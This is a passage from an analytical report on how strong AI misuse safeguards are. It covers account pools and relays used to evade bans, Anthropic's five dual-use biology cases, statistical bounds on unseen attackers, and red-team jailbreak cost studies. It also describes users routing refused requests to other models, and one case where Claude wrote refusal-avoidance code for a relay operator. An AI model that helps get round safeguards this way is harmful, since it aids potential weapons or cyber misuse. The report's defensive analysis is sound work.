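More than one explanation may be true. The figures on blocked requests would be especially useful, because most attackers don't know how strong a safeguard is until they try it. If almost nobody tried, deterrence probably explains little, unless attackers had heard from others that Fable wasn't worth the trouble.

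A developer could also test whether attackers switch models by strengthening the safeguards on one model and watching what happens on the rest. It would need to count attackers across all the models, because comparing one model with another makes the safeguard look too effective if attackers switch. Suppose that 100 attackers use each of two models, and that after the change the number falls to 40 on the newly guarded model and rises to 150 on the other. The guarded model now has 110 fewer attackers than the other, but the total has fallen only from 200 to 190.

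The safeguard may still have been worthwhile if the second model is less useful to attackers. If each attacker can do half as much harm with it, moving 50 of them there and stopping ten prevents as much harm as stopping 35, well below the drop of 60 on the guarded model. A developer can't see the attackers who leave for a competitor, so companies would have to compare records to measure displacement properly.

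It is reasonable to conclude from the public evidence that strong safeguards can drive away someone determined to copy a model, but not yet that they are the only reason hackers are absent from Fable.

### Models that nobody can ban

Some attackers may have switched to *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No provider can suspend these users' accounts or record their conversations, and they can leave out any separate classifier. Developers therefore can't tell from their own records how much attackers use these models, except when someone uses an open model alongside a hosted one.

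Some people who misuse frontier models also use models on their own machines or internal networks. The automated system that Google exposed in November 2026 combined frontier models with models running on the attackers' own machines, according to Otto. Anthropic found that a Chinese military researcher had used Claude to write software for choosing air-defense targets and had connected the software to a model on an internal network. If Claude refused part of such a project, the user could try the internal model instead.

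The best evidence about open models used in actual break-ins comes from the NCSC. Martin reports that it attributed attackers' greater speed, scale and persistence, and their lower costs, largely to the spread of hacking frameworks used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It didn't say how much open models and resellers each contributed. The split matters for safeguards because developers can disrupt resellers but can do almost nothing about models attackers have already downloaded.

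Hosted models still have advantages for attackers. Few people would pay rising prices for stolen accounts if free models did everything they wanted. In February 2026, Google reported that some services sold to criminals as independent models actually ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. Mitchell describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, turned on its AI services and then asked for more graphics processors to run AI workloads at the victim's expense.

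A developer should therefore regularly test how much more an attacker could do with its model than with the best open one. If the open model already gives the attacker enough help, stricter safeguards mostly inconvenience honest users. If it doesn't, the safeguards can delay the harm until open models catch up, and defenders can use that time to fix vulnerabilities or otherwise prepare.

### Many accounts, ordinary jailbreakers

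These cases give developers good reason to make three of their assumptions more pessimistic. They should expect an organized attacker to have hundreds of accounts, and a well-funded one to have thousands. They should expect a ban to interrupt such an attacker for days at most. They should also assume that any attacker may use several models, including the same developer's older ones, so a safeguard on the newest model only prevents misuse of capabilities that the other models lack.

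Attackers can buy accounts or steal keys without being good at jailbreaking or knowing how a classifier works. To notice that 500 apparent customers are one, a developer needs to link accounts through payment details, network addresses and similar patterns of requests, and to share what it finds with other companies. Making a model more resistant to clever prompts won't help with this. Where a single answer could do great harm, the classifier should give no weight to an account's good history, because the person making the request may not be the one who built that history.

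Having many accounts can partly make up for a lack of skill, however. One of the Chinese labs sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

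1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, ten attempts have about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a working jailbreak, while 12,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. If the developer banned each account after ten failures, the attacker would need up to 1,200 accounts, which is well within the size of the pools Anthropic found. The true chance is lower because real attempts aren't fully independent: a classifier that stops one trick will usually stop similar ones. Even so, a developer that measures how often a single attempt gets past its safeguard should also estimate how many attempts an attacker can make.

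## Anthropic's five cases of biological research

Some of the people who reached Claude through relays were working scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used its models for work that could help develop biological weapons. As far as the company knew, no other developer had published such evidence about its own platform. Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, and it does not claim that any of them meant harm.

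It is hardest to decide how strong safeguards should be for biological weapons. An attack could kill millions of people, but no known mass-casualty attack has involved a model's help, so developers have to decide how much ordinary research to obstruct without such an attack to learn from.

### Who the users were and how they hid

All five cases involved *dual-use* research, which can serve either beneficial or harmful ends.

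| Research | How the users hid | Models they reached | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, planned for a military institute | A platform that sent traffic through the United States and a service that keeps no records | Claude for some tasks, a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse | Blocked the requests for help with the grant application |
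| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A rented US server and a privacy email service | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A reseller relay with more than a dozen customers | Opus 5 | Let it through |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Evasion of regional blocks | Not disclosed | Let most of it through |
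| Redesigning toxins for a national program | Evasion of regional blocks, and vague wording in reports | Not disclosed | Let most of it through |

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developer knew these customers disliked refusals and had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

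Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that retain no data. The operator also added an automated check that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

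The platform had stopped trying to beat the classifier and turned to another model instead. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't name that model or say whether it answered, so outsiders can't tell whether the refusals slowed the research or only moved it to the other model.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to plan experiments, analyze data and edit text. The data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic judged that the project was at a very early stage and that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

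The relay in the third case exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, but the customer with the virus project needed only about an hour. In that time Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. Anthropic had assumed in 2025 that attackers would need dozens of queries over weeks, which fits the bird flu researcher much better than this customer. But a grant application is far from a weapon, and someone trying to build a weapon would presumably come back with more questions.

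The two toxin researchers had state support and described mainly medical goals, such as new painkillers. One told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports.

To see how much similar work there was, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. The search covered only institutions that already worried the company, and both toxin researchers lost their accounts for evading regional blocks. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about scientists who do similar work under their own names in countries where Claude is available.

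### A classifier built for novices

Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. That was a reasonable priority in 2025, when its evaluations showed that models such as Opus 4 were far from able to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. The company is no longer confident that this is true of its current models. It launched Fable 5 with stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology.

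The older design worked fairly well within its intended area. It blocked the virus proposal and kept the bird flu researcher on models that can't do expert-level biology. But restricting someone to weaker models protects people only while those models stay weak, and each generation's cheapest model tends to be better than the previous generation's.

Reporters at The New York Times tested the same arrangement by asking Claude about a microbe that attacks crops (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). Claude refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which then went into detail. An Anthropic safety leader told the newspaper that the company deliberately directs users to older models because they are less likely to give harmful information. That may be true on average, but switching to an older model evidently wasn't enough of a safeguard here.

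The toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded, which Anthropic says was "by design". These researchers were studying new compounds, not asking for the recipe for a known weapon. Such a compound can become a medicine or a poison. For example, several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines.

A stricter classifier would mostly block honest scientists. Suppose one in 1,000 scientists who ask dual-use questions works for a weapons program, and a classifier blocks 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. Among 100,000 scientists, it would block 90 of the 100 weapons researchers and 4,995 innocent people, so more than 98 percent of those it blocked would have done nothing wrong.

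Current models appear to be much less accurate than that. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Even the combination with the highest refusal rate on hazardous tasks let through more than a third of them.

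### Why skilled attackers rarely say what they want

Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to build a biological weapon either doesn't know the chatbot's developer looks for such requests or doesn't care. Anthropic therefore treats open malice as a sign that the person is probably not very sophisticated. A trained scientist can ask for the same help one ordinary research question at a time, with a real institution and a plausible medical reason behind each one.

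The scientist may even believe that the research is legitimate. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Neither a classifier nor an interviewer would have detected bad intentions in most of them.

The main evidence from another developer concerns people who did say what they wanted. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Most of the questions were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts who reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, and the instructions were simple enough for a high school student. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It told the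 Journal that it notifies them when it considers a danger credible and real.

Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have continued since then, so it isn't clear what period the count covers. The Decoder also reports that executives had told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

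Hundreds of openly harmful requests are good evidence that some people will simply ask a model for help, and that safeguards against novices are needed. They don't show how many skilled attackers there are, because a skilled attacker's requests would look like a virologist's questions about data. The users OpenAI found had stated a harmful interest but mostly showed no sign of expertise, while those Anthropic found had expertise but had not stated any wish to harm anyone.

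A case in India comes closer to combining the two. Police in Gujarat accused a 35-year-old physician of trying to extract the poison ricin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that, judging from public reports, the information was already easy to find. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, and police arrested the doctor before any attack, so the case is weak evidence about catastrophic weapons. But it does mean developers can't say there is no record of attempted biological misuse.

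The virologist Gustavo Palacios compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, and told the Times that he worried more about experienced people using AI. If Palacios is right, the people with the best chance of causing a catastrophe are also the least likely to show up in a count of obvious requests.

### What zero observed attacks can show

A record with no attackers in it still puts a limit on how common they can be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article addressed particularly to surgeons, explains a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. Suppose that each of n users has the same small chance p of being an attacker, and that the developer would detect every attacker. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

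(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A higher p would make it very unlikely for the developer to have seen nobody. This is the 95 percent upper bound. If the developer would detect only a fraction d of attackers, the bound rises to

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If a developer has 100 million users and would detect one attacker in ten, the bound is 3 in 10 million. Having seen no attackers is therefore consistent with there being up to about 30 among its users.

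The number of users cancels out of that last step, so the bound on the number of attackers is 3/d whether the developer has a million users or a billion. An empty record becomes more reassuring only if detection improves. If d falls to 1 percent, the bound rises to 300.

For biological research, d may well be that low, because the developer has to notice the user and also recognize what the user is doing. If it notices half of the attackers and correctly identifies 2 percent of those it notices, d is 1 percent. The second step is hard. Anthropic's investigators examined five sets of users closely and still couldn't say whether any of them meant harm. This difficulty is part of the reason the count of confirmed attackers is zero.

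The calculation also assumes that attackers escape detection independently. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer's tools catch 20 percent of attackers, and an even chance that all the attackers use a channel the tools can't read. The average detection rate is still 10 percent. But however many attackers there are, the chance of seeing none of them is at least 50 percent, so the empty record sets no upper bound on their number. Services that retain no data could create this kind of shared blind spot.

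The rule also assumes a count of people, while a developer usually counts accounts. Its result applies only to the period in which the developer was watching, and a more capable model may attract attackers who had no use for the previous one.

Completed attacks should be easier to count than attackers, although investigators could mistake a deliberate release of some diseases for a natural outbreak. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no known mass-casualty biological attack since then has involved AI. If we assume a steady rate and apply the same rule to years instead of users, the upper bound is three attacks every four years. That rate would be unacceptable. Bringing the bound down to one attack per century would take 300 years without an attack, so a clean record can't become long enough to justify weak safeguards against a harm this large.

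This does not make 30 attackers a good estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a 95 percent upper bound to be conservative can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. For example, suppose one model has 1 million users, another has 100 million, and no attackers have been observed on either. The upper bound on the rate of attackers is 100 times as high for the first model. A developer that divided its safety budget according to those bounds would spend almost all of it on the model with less data, even if the two were equally dangerous. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information to make a candid estimate.

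The New York Times counts a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, nearly all fairly small, and reports that most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely. Thirty serious attackers on one company's platform would roughly equal that worldwide total. More people try than succeed, and dozens of experts told the paper that AI and other technologies are widening the pool of people who could do harm. Even so, a sensible best guess for the number of serious attackers on the platform is probably well below 30.

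A low estimate can still justify strong safeguards. With invented numbers, suppose that a developer expects one serious attacker a year, that the model gives this person an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill a million people:

1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

The second number matters as much as the first. Observed misuse provides very little evidence about it, so a developer has to estimate it from evaluations of the model and studies of what people can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

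### Ordinary science or an early warning

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, called the five cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also reviewed the report early, said it provided real-world support for concerns about covert misuse.

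Weber's description goes further than the evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the mosquito-borne virus research into a weapon. Anthropic concludes that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work, but says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, gave Gounder a more skeptical assessment. All the pathogens in the report already cause disease somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious. Military institutes, including American ones, do a lot of ordinary research on infections that threaten their troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons program, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and any other signs that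 the country has such a program, but a company looking at chat logs has little of this information.

The efforts to hide are also weaker evidence than they seem. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but a scientist might also just want the best tools for their career. How much an observation should change a developer's mind depends on this ratio:

chance of hiding if the work is for a weapon ÷ chance of hiding if it is not

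Anyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to get around the regional block, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. The chance of doing so is close to 1 in both cases, and so is the ratio of the two chances, so getting around the block is almost no evidence of the person's purpose. The vague progress reports deserve more weight because the block gave the researcher no reason to write them that way, though the researcher might have been following secrecy rules or trying to avoid a mistaken refusal.

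*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay that predates the report, makes a broader objection. It argues that restrictions should rest on data and careful study, not on the ability to imagine a catastrophe. It adds that restrictions would achieve only a short delay, because Chinese models would catch up in less than a year. But only a pandemic would provide the data to settle the question of pandemic risk, and even a short delay can be useful if defenders use it.

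The skeptics are probably right that most or all of the five cases were ordinary science. The cases should still change a developer's assumptions about its users' skill and access, though they shouldn't persuade it that more users want to build weapons. Trained researchers with laboratories and state funding are already using frontier models covertly, and a classifier aimed at novices lets much of their work through. If one of these researchers did have a harmful purpose, the classifier couldn't reliably pick that person out. The case for acting ahead of the evidence rests on this gap, the size of the possible harm, and the models' growing ability.

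### Checking the user as well as the request

If the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a developer can try to find out who is asking. Anthropic concluded that trusted access programs are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. It would keep classifiers for the most dangerous content and use information about accounts and institutions to decide who can access the rest. It also wants to retain some data to identify misuse.

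*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) had already made the general argument that, for requests between clearly safe and clearly harmful, any rule that ignores the user's identity will block some honest people and help some dangerous ones. Its proposed system detects such requests and then uses verified information about the user to decide. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu makes a similar case about sensitive data on viruses. Pannu thinks legitimate scientists should be able to get the data, but nobody should post it where anyone can download it anonymously.

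OpenAI has adopted this approach too. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialized biology model in April, available at first only to approved business customers in the United States. Eligible organizations elsewhere could apply from September 11, the day after Anthropic published its cases. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure settings. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate program that lets vetted organizations use OpenAI's general models for biology.

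Two competitors chose the same solution, which is some evidence in its favor. It also suits them commercially, since drug companies such as Moderna and Amgen are valuable customers and can pass this kind of check more easily than a small laboratory can. Even scientists who could qualify are losing patience with current safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and co-author of the refusal study, who described using frontier AI in May 2026 as a daily "experience of frustration". Trusted access could mean fewer restrictions for researchers like Boyle.

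It is less clear that vetting would catch the most dangerous people. Most Biopreparat scientists could have honestly told an interviewer that they were doing defensive research. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans, to a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, who would presumably have qualified for any such program. Vetting works better for excluding institutions than for judging individuals' intentions. Weber wants to use it that way, to deny these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. This would also exclude many honest scientists, giving them the same reason to use relays as the users in Anthropic's cases.

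Under trusted access, a developer should therefore design the restricted model's safeguards less for anonymous novices and more for a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory, or a thief with that employee's login. The developer should record what approved users do and look for work that doesn't fit the project described in their application. It also needs to apply the same rules to partners that resell its models, because the scientists in the first of Anthropic's cases kept using its models through resellers after the ban.

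## How much effort testers need to break safeguards

The record of AI misuse includes no confirmed biological attackers, so developers can't use it to judge whether their safeguards would stop one. Developers and governments therefore ask people to attack the safeguards under controlled conditions. They report how much effort testers spent before a safeguard failed, measured in hours, messages or dollars.

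A tester's success is more informative than a failure. If a tester breaks a safeguard in seven hours, anyone with the same skill and access needs at most seven hours, and someone with a better method might need less. A tester who gives up after 1,000 hours has not established a minimum, because somebody else may already know a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to apply.

### A crowd, then a machine

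The classifiers that Anthropic announced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) have had more public testing than most safeguards. In early 2025, the company challenged the public to break them, and participants sent over 300,000 messages in about 3,700 hours of work. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they found one universal jailbreak.

One success in 3,700 hours is too little data to estimate how long a universal jailbreak takes to find. If participants found them independently at a steady rate, the result would be consistent (at 95 percent confidence) with an average of anywhere from 660 to 146,000 hours per jailbreak. The total also combines the work of many people, most of whom failed, and the person who succeeded presumably spent only a small part of those hours.

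Anthropic's next version did better in some respects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of human testing. To count as universal, an attack had to get answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The new system also refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing than the original.

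Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If universal jailbreaks had still taken 3,700 hours on average to find, testers would have found none in that time almost two-thirds of the time. The stronger evidence is that testers found vulnerabilities of any kind less often in this system than in the others Anthropic evaluated, and took longer to find the first one.

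In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method that broke defenses that people had struggled to break. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the method found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's original type of classifier with 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took 800,000 queries and about $210. The participants in Anthropic's challenge had needed about half as many messages for their one success, but at a hypothetical $50 an hour, their time would have been worth $185,000.

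On biological questions that weren't used to develop the jailbreak, the answers from Anthropic's model contained, on average, 26 percent of the technical details AISI was looking for, or 68 percent after AISI improved its prompts. Even so, Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met the standard for its bounty.

The $330 also excludes most of the work and expense of an attack. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. Suppose a classifier flags half of an attacker's queries, the developer bans each account after 100 flags, and a new account costs $5. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries. That expense would deter a hobbyist but not the companies that used thousands of accounts to copy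 Claude.

Once someone has developed an automated method, though, other people can use it without repeating the research. AISI withheld some details for this reason, and both companies have built defenses against the method. Even so, developers should no longer assume that a universal jailbreak requires thousands of hours of human work. They should also look for suspicious patterns across many queries, as AISI recommends, because a classifier that judges each query separately gives the attacker a new chance with every query.

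### Ten minutes and seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long AISI's own experts took to break the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first model to answer a range of biological misuse requests and more than seven hours for the second, about a 40-fold increase. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

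This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but the factor of 40 is imprecise. It compares one attack on each of two models, and the two times don't cover the same work. The expert broke the first model with a publicly known jailbreak, so the ten minutes doesn't include the time someone else spent discovering it. The second model required a new jailbreak, and the seven hours includes the work of finding it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same results, Davies, a member of the AISI team, calls time to break a model a "pretty rough metric".

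The improvement also didn't extend to every kind of harmful request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed to break safeguards for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses.

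AISI had broken every model it tested by the time of both the report and the talk. So if other testers find no universal jailbreak, a developer should assume that one probably exists and that they missed it.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The hours that different teams need to break safeguards are hard to compare, because one team may be better than another. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that Adam Gleave leads, avoided this problem by running the same attacks against several companies' models in summer 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their claim that simple public techniques still worked on two of four frontier models on these tests.

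The team assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These could form more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that had worked well in the past.

They tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, split evenly among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half asked for technical details with no legitimate use, and the rest were more general but obviously harmful.

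Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the team used three stages. They first tried a combination on eight requests in one area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests in that area, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests. This is an easier standard than Anthropic's, which required detailed answers to every target question.

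| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of each one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

An AI model graded the answers. The researchers checked its grades against human labels for 600 answers and found that it missed about 24 percent of the real jailbreaks but counted only 2 percent of the failures as successes. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros, because people who read 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

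The average cost is the amount the team spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks the team found. It doesn't include the work of building the toolkit. It may also be a poor guide to what an attacker would spend to find just one jailbreak, because many of the jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate that accounts for near-duplicates. Depending on the area, it was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

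The cost of breaking a model's safeguards can vary widely with the method. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards under the first method and $206 under the second. These figures are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Neither range covers biology, where the random combinations produced no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The expert's combinations didn't produce one on Grok 4.5 either, although they had produced ten on the earlier Grok 4.3. The detailed results therefore don't fully support the launch statement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area. A developer that read only that claim could conclude that Grok's biological safeguards were as weak as its others.

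For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200, if one existed. The estimate has the form

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

None of the 1,000 random combinations worked. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 333 combinations on average to find one that works.

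This is a lower bound only for someone who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection. The tests did not include adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Gleave acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

A better method can greatly reduce the effort needed to break safeguards. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 46 percent compared with 2 percent. The expert tended to do best in the same areas where random combinations did best, so a developer can use random testing, which takes little effort, to find where its safeguards are weakest.

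### A model that passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had disclosed that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected that further testing would find similar ones.

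On August 3, less than a week after FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The jailbreak may have been one of AISI's. Either way, the estimate of at least $14,200 didn't rule out a skilled team jailbreaking the model in a few hours.

However, AISI's testers had information that an outsider wouldn't have. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its policies, and told them immediately how its classifiers had labeled each attempt. A few hours is therefore an upper bound only for experts with this information, and ordinary criminals could need longer.

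OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With the best one it found, the model completed 10 percent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards on, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. At a hypothetical $1 per processor-hour, the search would have cost more than $700,000. AISI found other jailbreaks in hours, so the amount a developer spends on testing is a poor guide to how much an attacker would have to spend.

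OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added defenses against them. If OpenAI had relied only on the outside companies, it might have concluded that there were no jailbreaks left to find.

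Few comparable figures exist for later models. The security company F5 regularly ranks models by security, and its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in August and Grok 4.5 last. In a later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Grok's safeguards may have improved a lot in a short time, which would fit with AISI's view that the effort a company makes matters most. But F5's ranking is weaker evidence than a repeat of FAR.AI's tests would be, because it doesn't measure what an attack costs and F5 sells AI security products.

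### Why the success rate per attempt misleads

Developers often report the share of attacks a model resists. In one set of cyber jailbreak tests, for example, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying.

Repeated attempts add up, as they did for the Chinese lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, so even a safeguard that stops 99.99 percent of attempts can fail. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 30,000. These numbers are small for an automated attacker, since AISI's method made more than 600,000 queries.

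These figures are lower if the attempts aren't independent. If half of all attackers have a method with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success per attempt, and the other half have one that never works, the average is still 1 in 10,000, but only 43 percent of attackers will succeed within 10,000 attempts. Those whose method never works would have to change it to succeed, however many times they tried.

OpenAI partly addresses this problem by testing Astra against attackers who get different numbers of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts. Other developers could report their results in the same way. A chart of success rate by number of attempts would be much more informative than a single rate, especially if it covered the classifiers as well as the model.

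Bans can change the picture completely. If each attempt has a chance p of success and a chance d of getting the account banned, the chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is about

p ÷ (p + d)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1 in 100, an attacker with one account has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding. An attacker with 100 accounts is back to a 63 percent chance unless the developer links the accounts.

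A rate limit mainly slows attackers down. If an account can make 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take more than three months, and the developer may have changed its classifiers by then. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in a day.

Monitoring can also stop an attacker after a jailbreak has worked. If the developer has a 10 percent chance of noticing each harmful answer, someone who needs 50 answers has about a 0.5 percent chance of getting them all unnoticed, while a thief who needs one exploit has a 90 percent chance of getting it unnoticed.

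OpenAI makes a similar argument for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI reasons that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort grows exponentially. That is true if a single failure ends the attack, but if the attacker can retry each exchange until it works, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. So the argument depends on bans or monitoring that prevent endless retries.

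### How testers differ from attackers

To estimate risk from testers' effort, a developer has to consider whether a real attacker would find the same job easier or harder. Testers have some advantages. They often know more about the safeguards, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they don't have to replace banned accounts or hide from the police. They may also have worked with the same company for years. OpenAI's private testers, for instance, build up knowledge of its safeguards from one model to the next.

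Most attackers are also less skilled than professional testers, but they can copy a shared jailbreak. A developer should compare its testers with the most skilled person likely to share one, rather than with the average user.

Other differences favor attackers. Testers stop when their contract or contest ends, while a committed group can wait for a new jailbreak to appear. Some attackers pay nothing for their queries because they use stolen keys. Attackers can also choose whichever model is easiest to break. A tester assigned to Claude Fable 5 has to keep attacking it, but an attacker with the same technique can try Grok instead.

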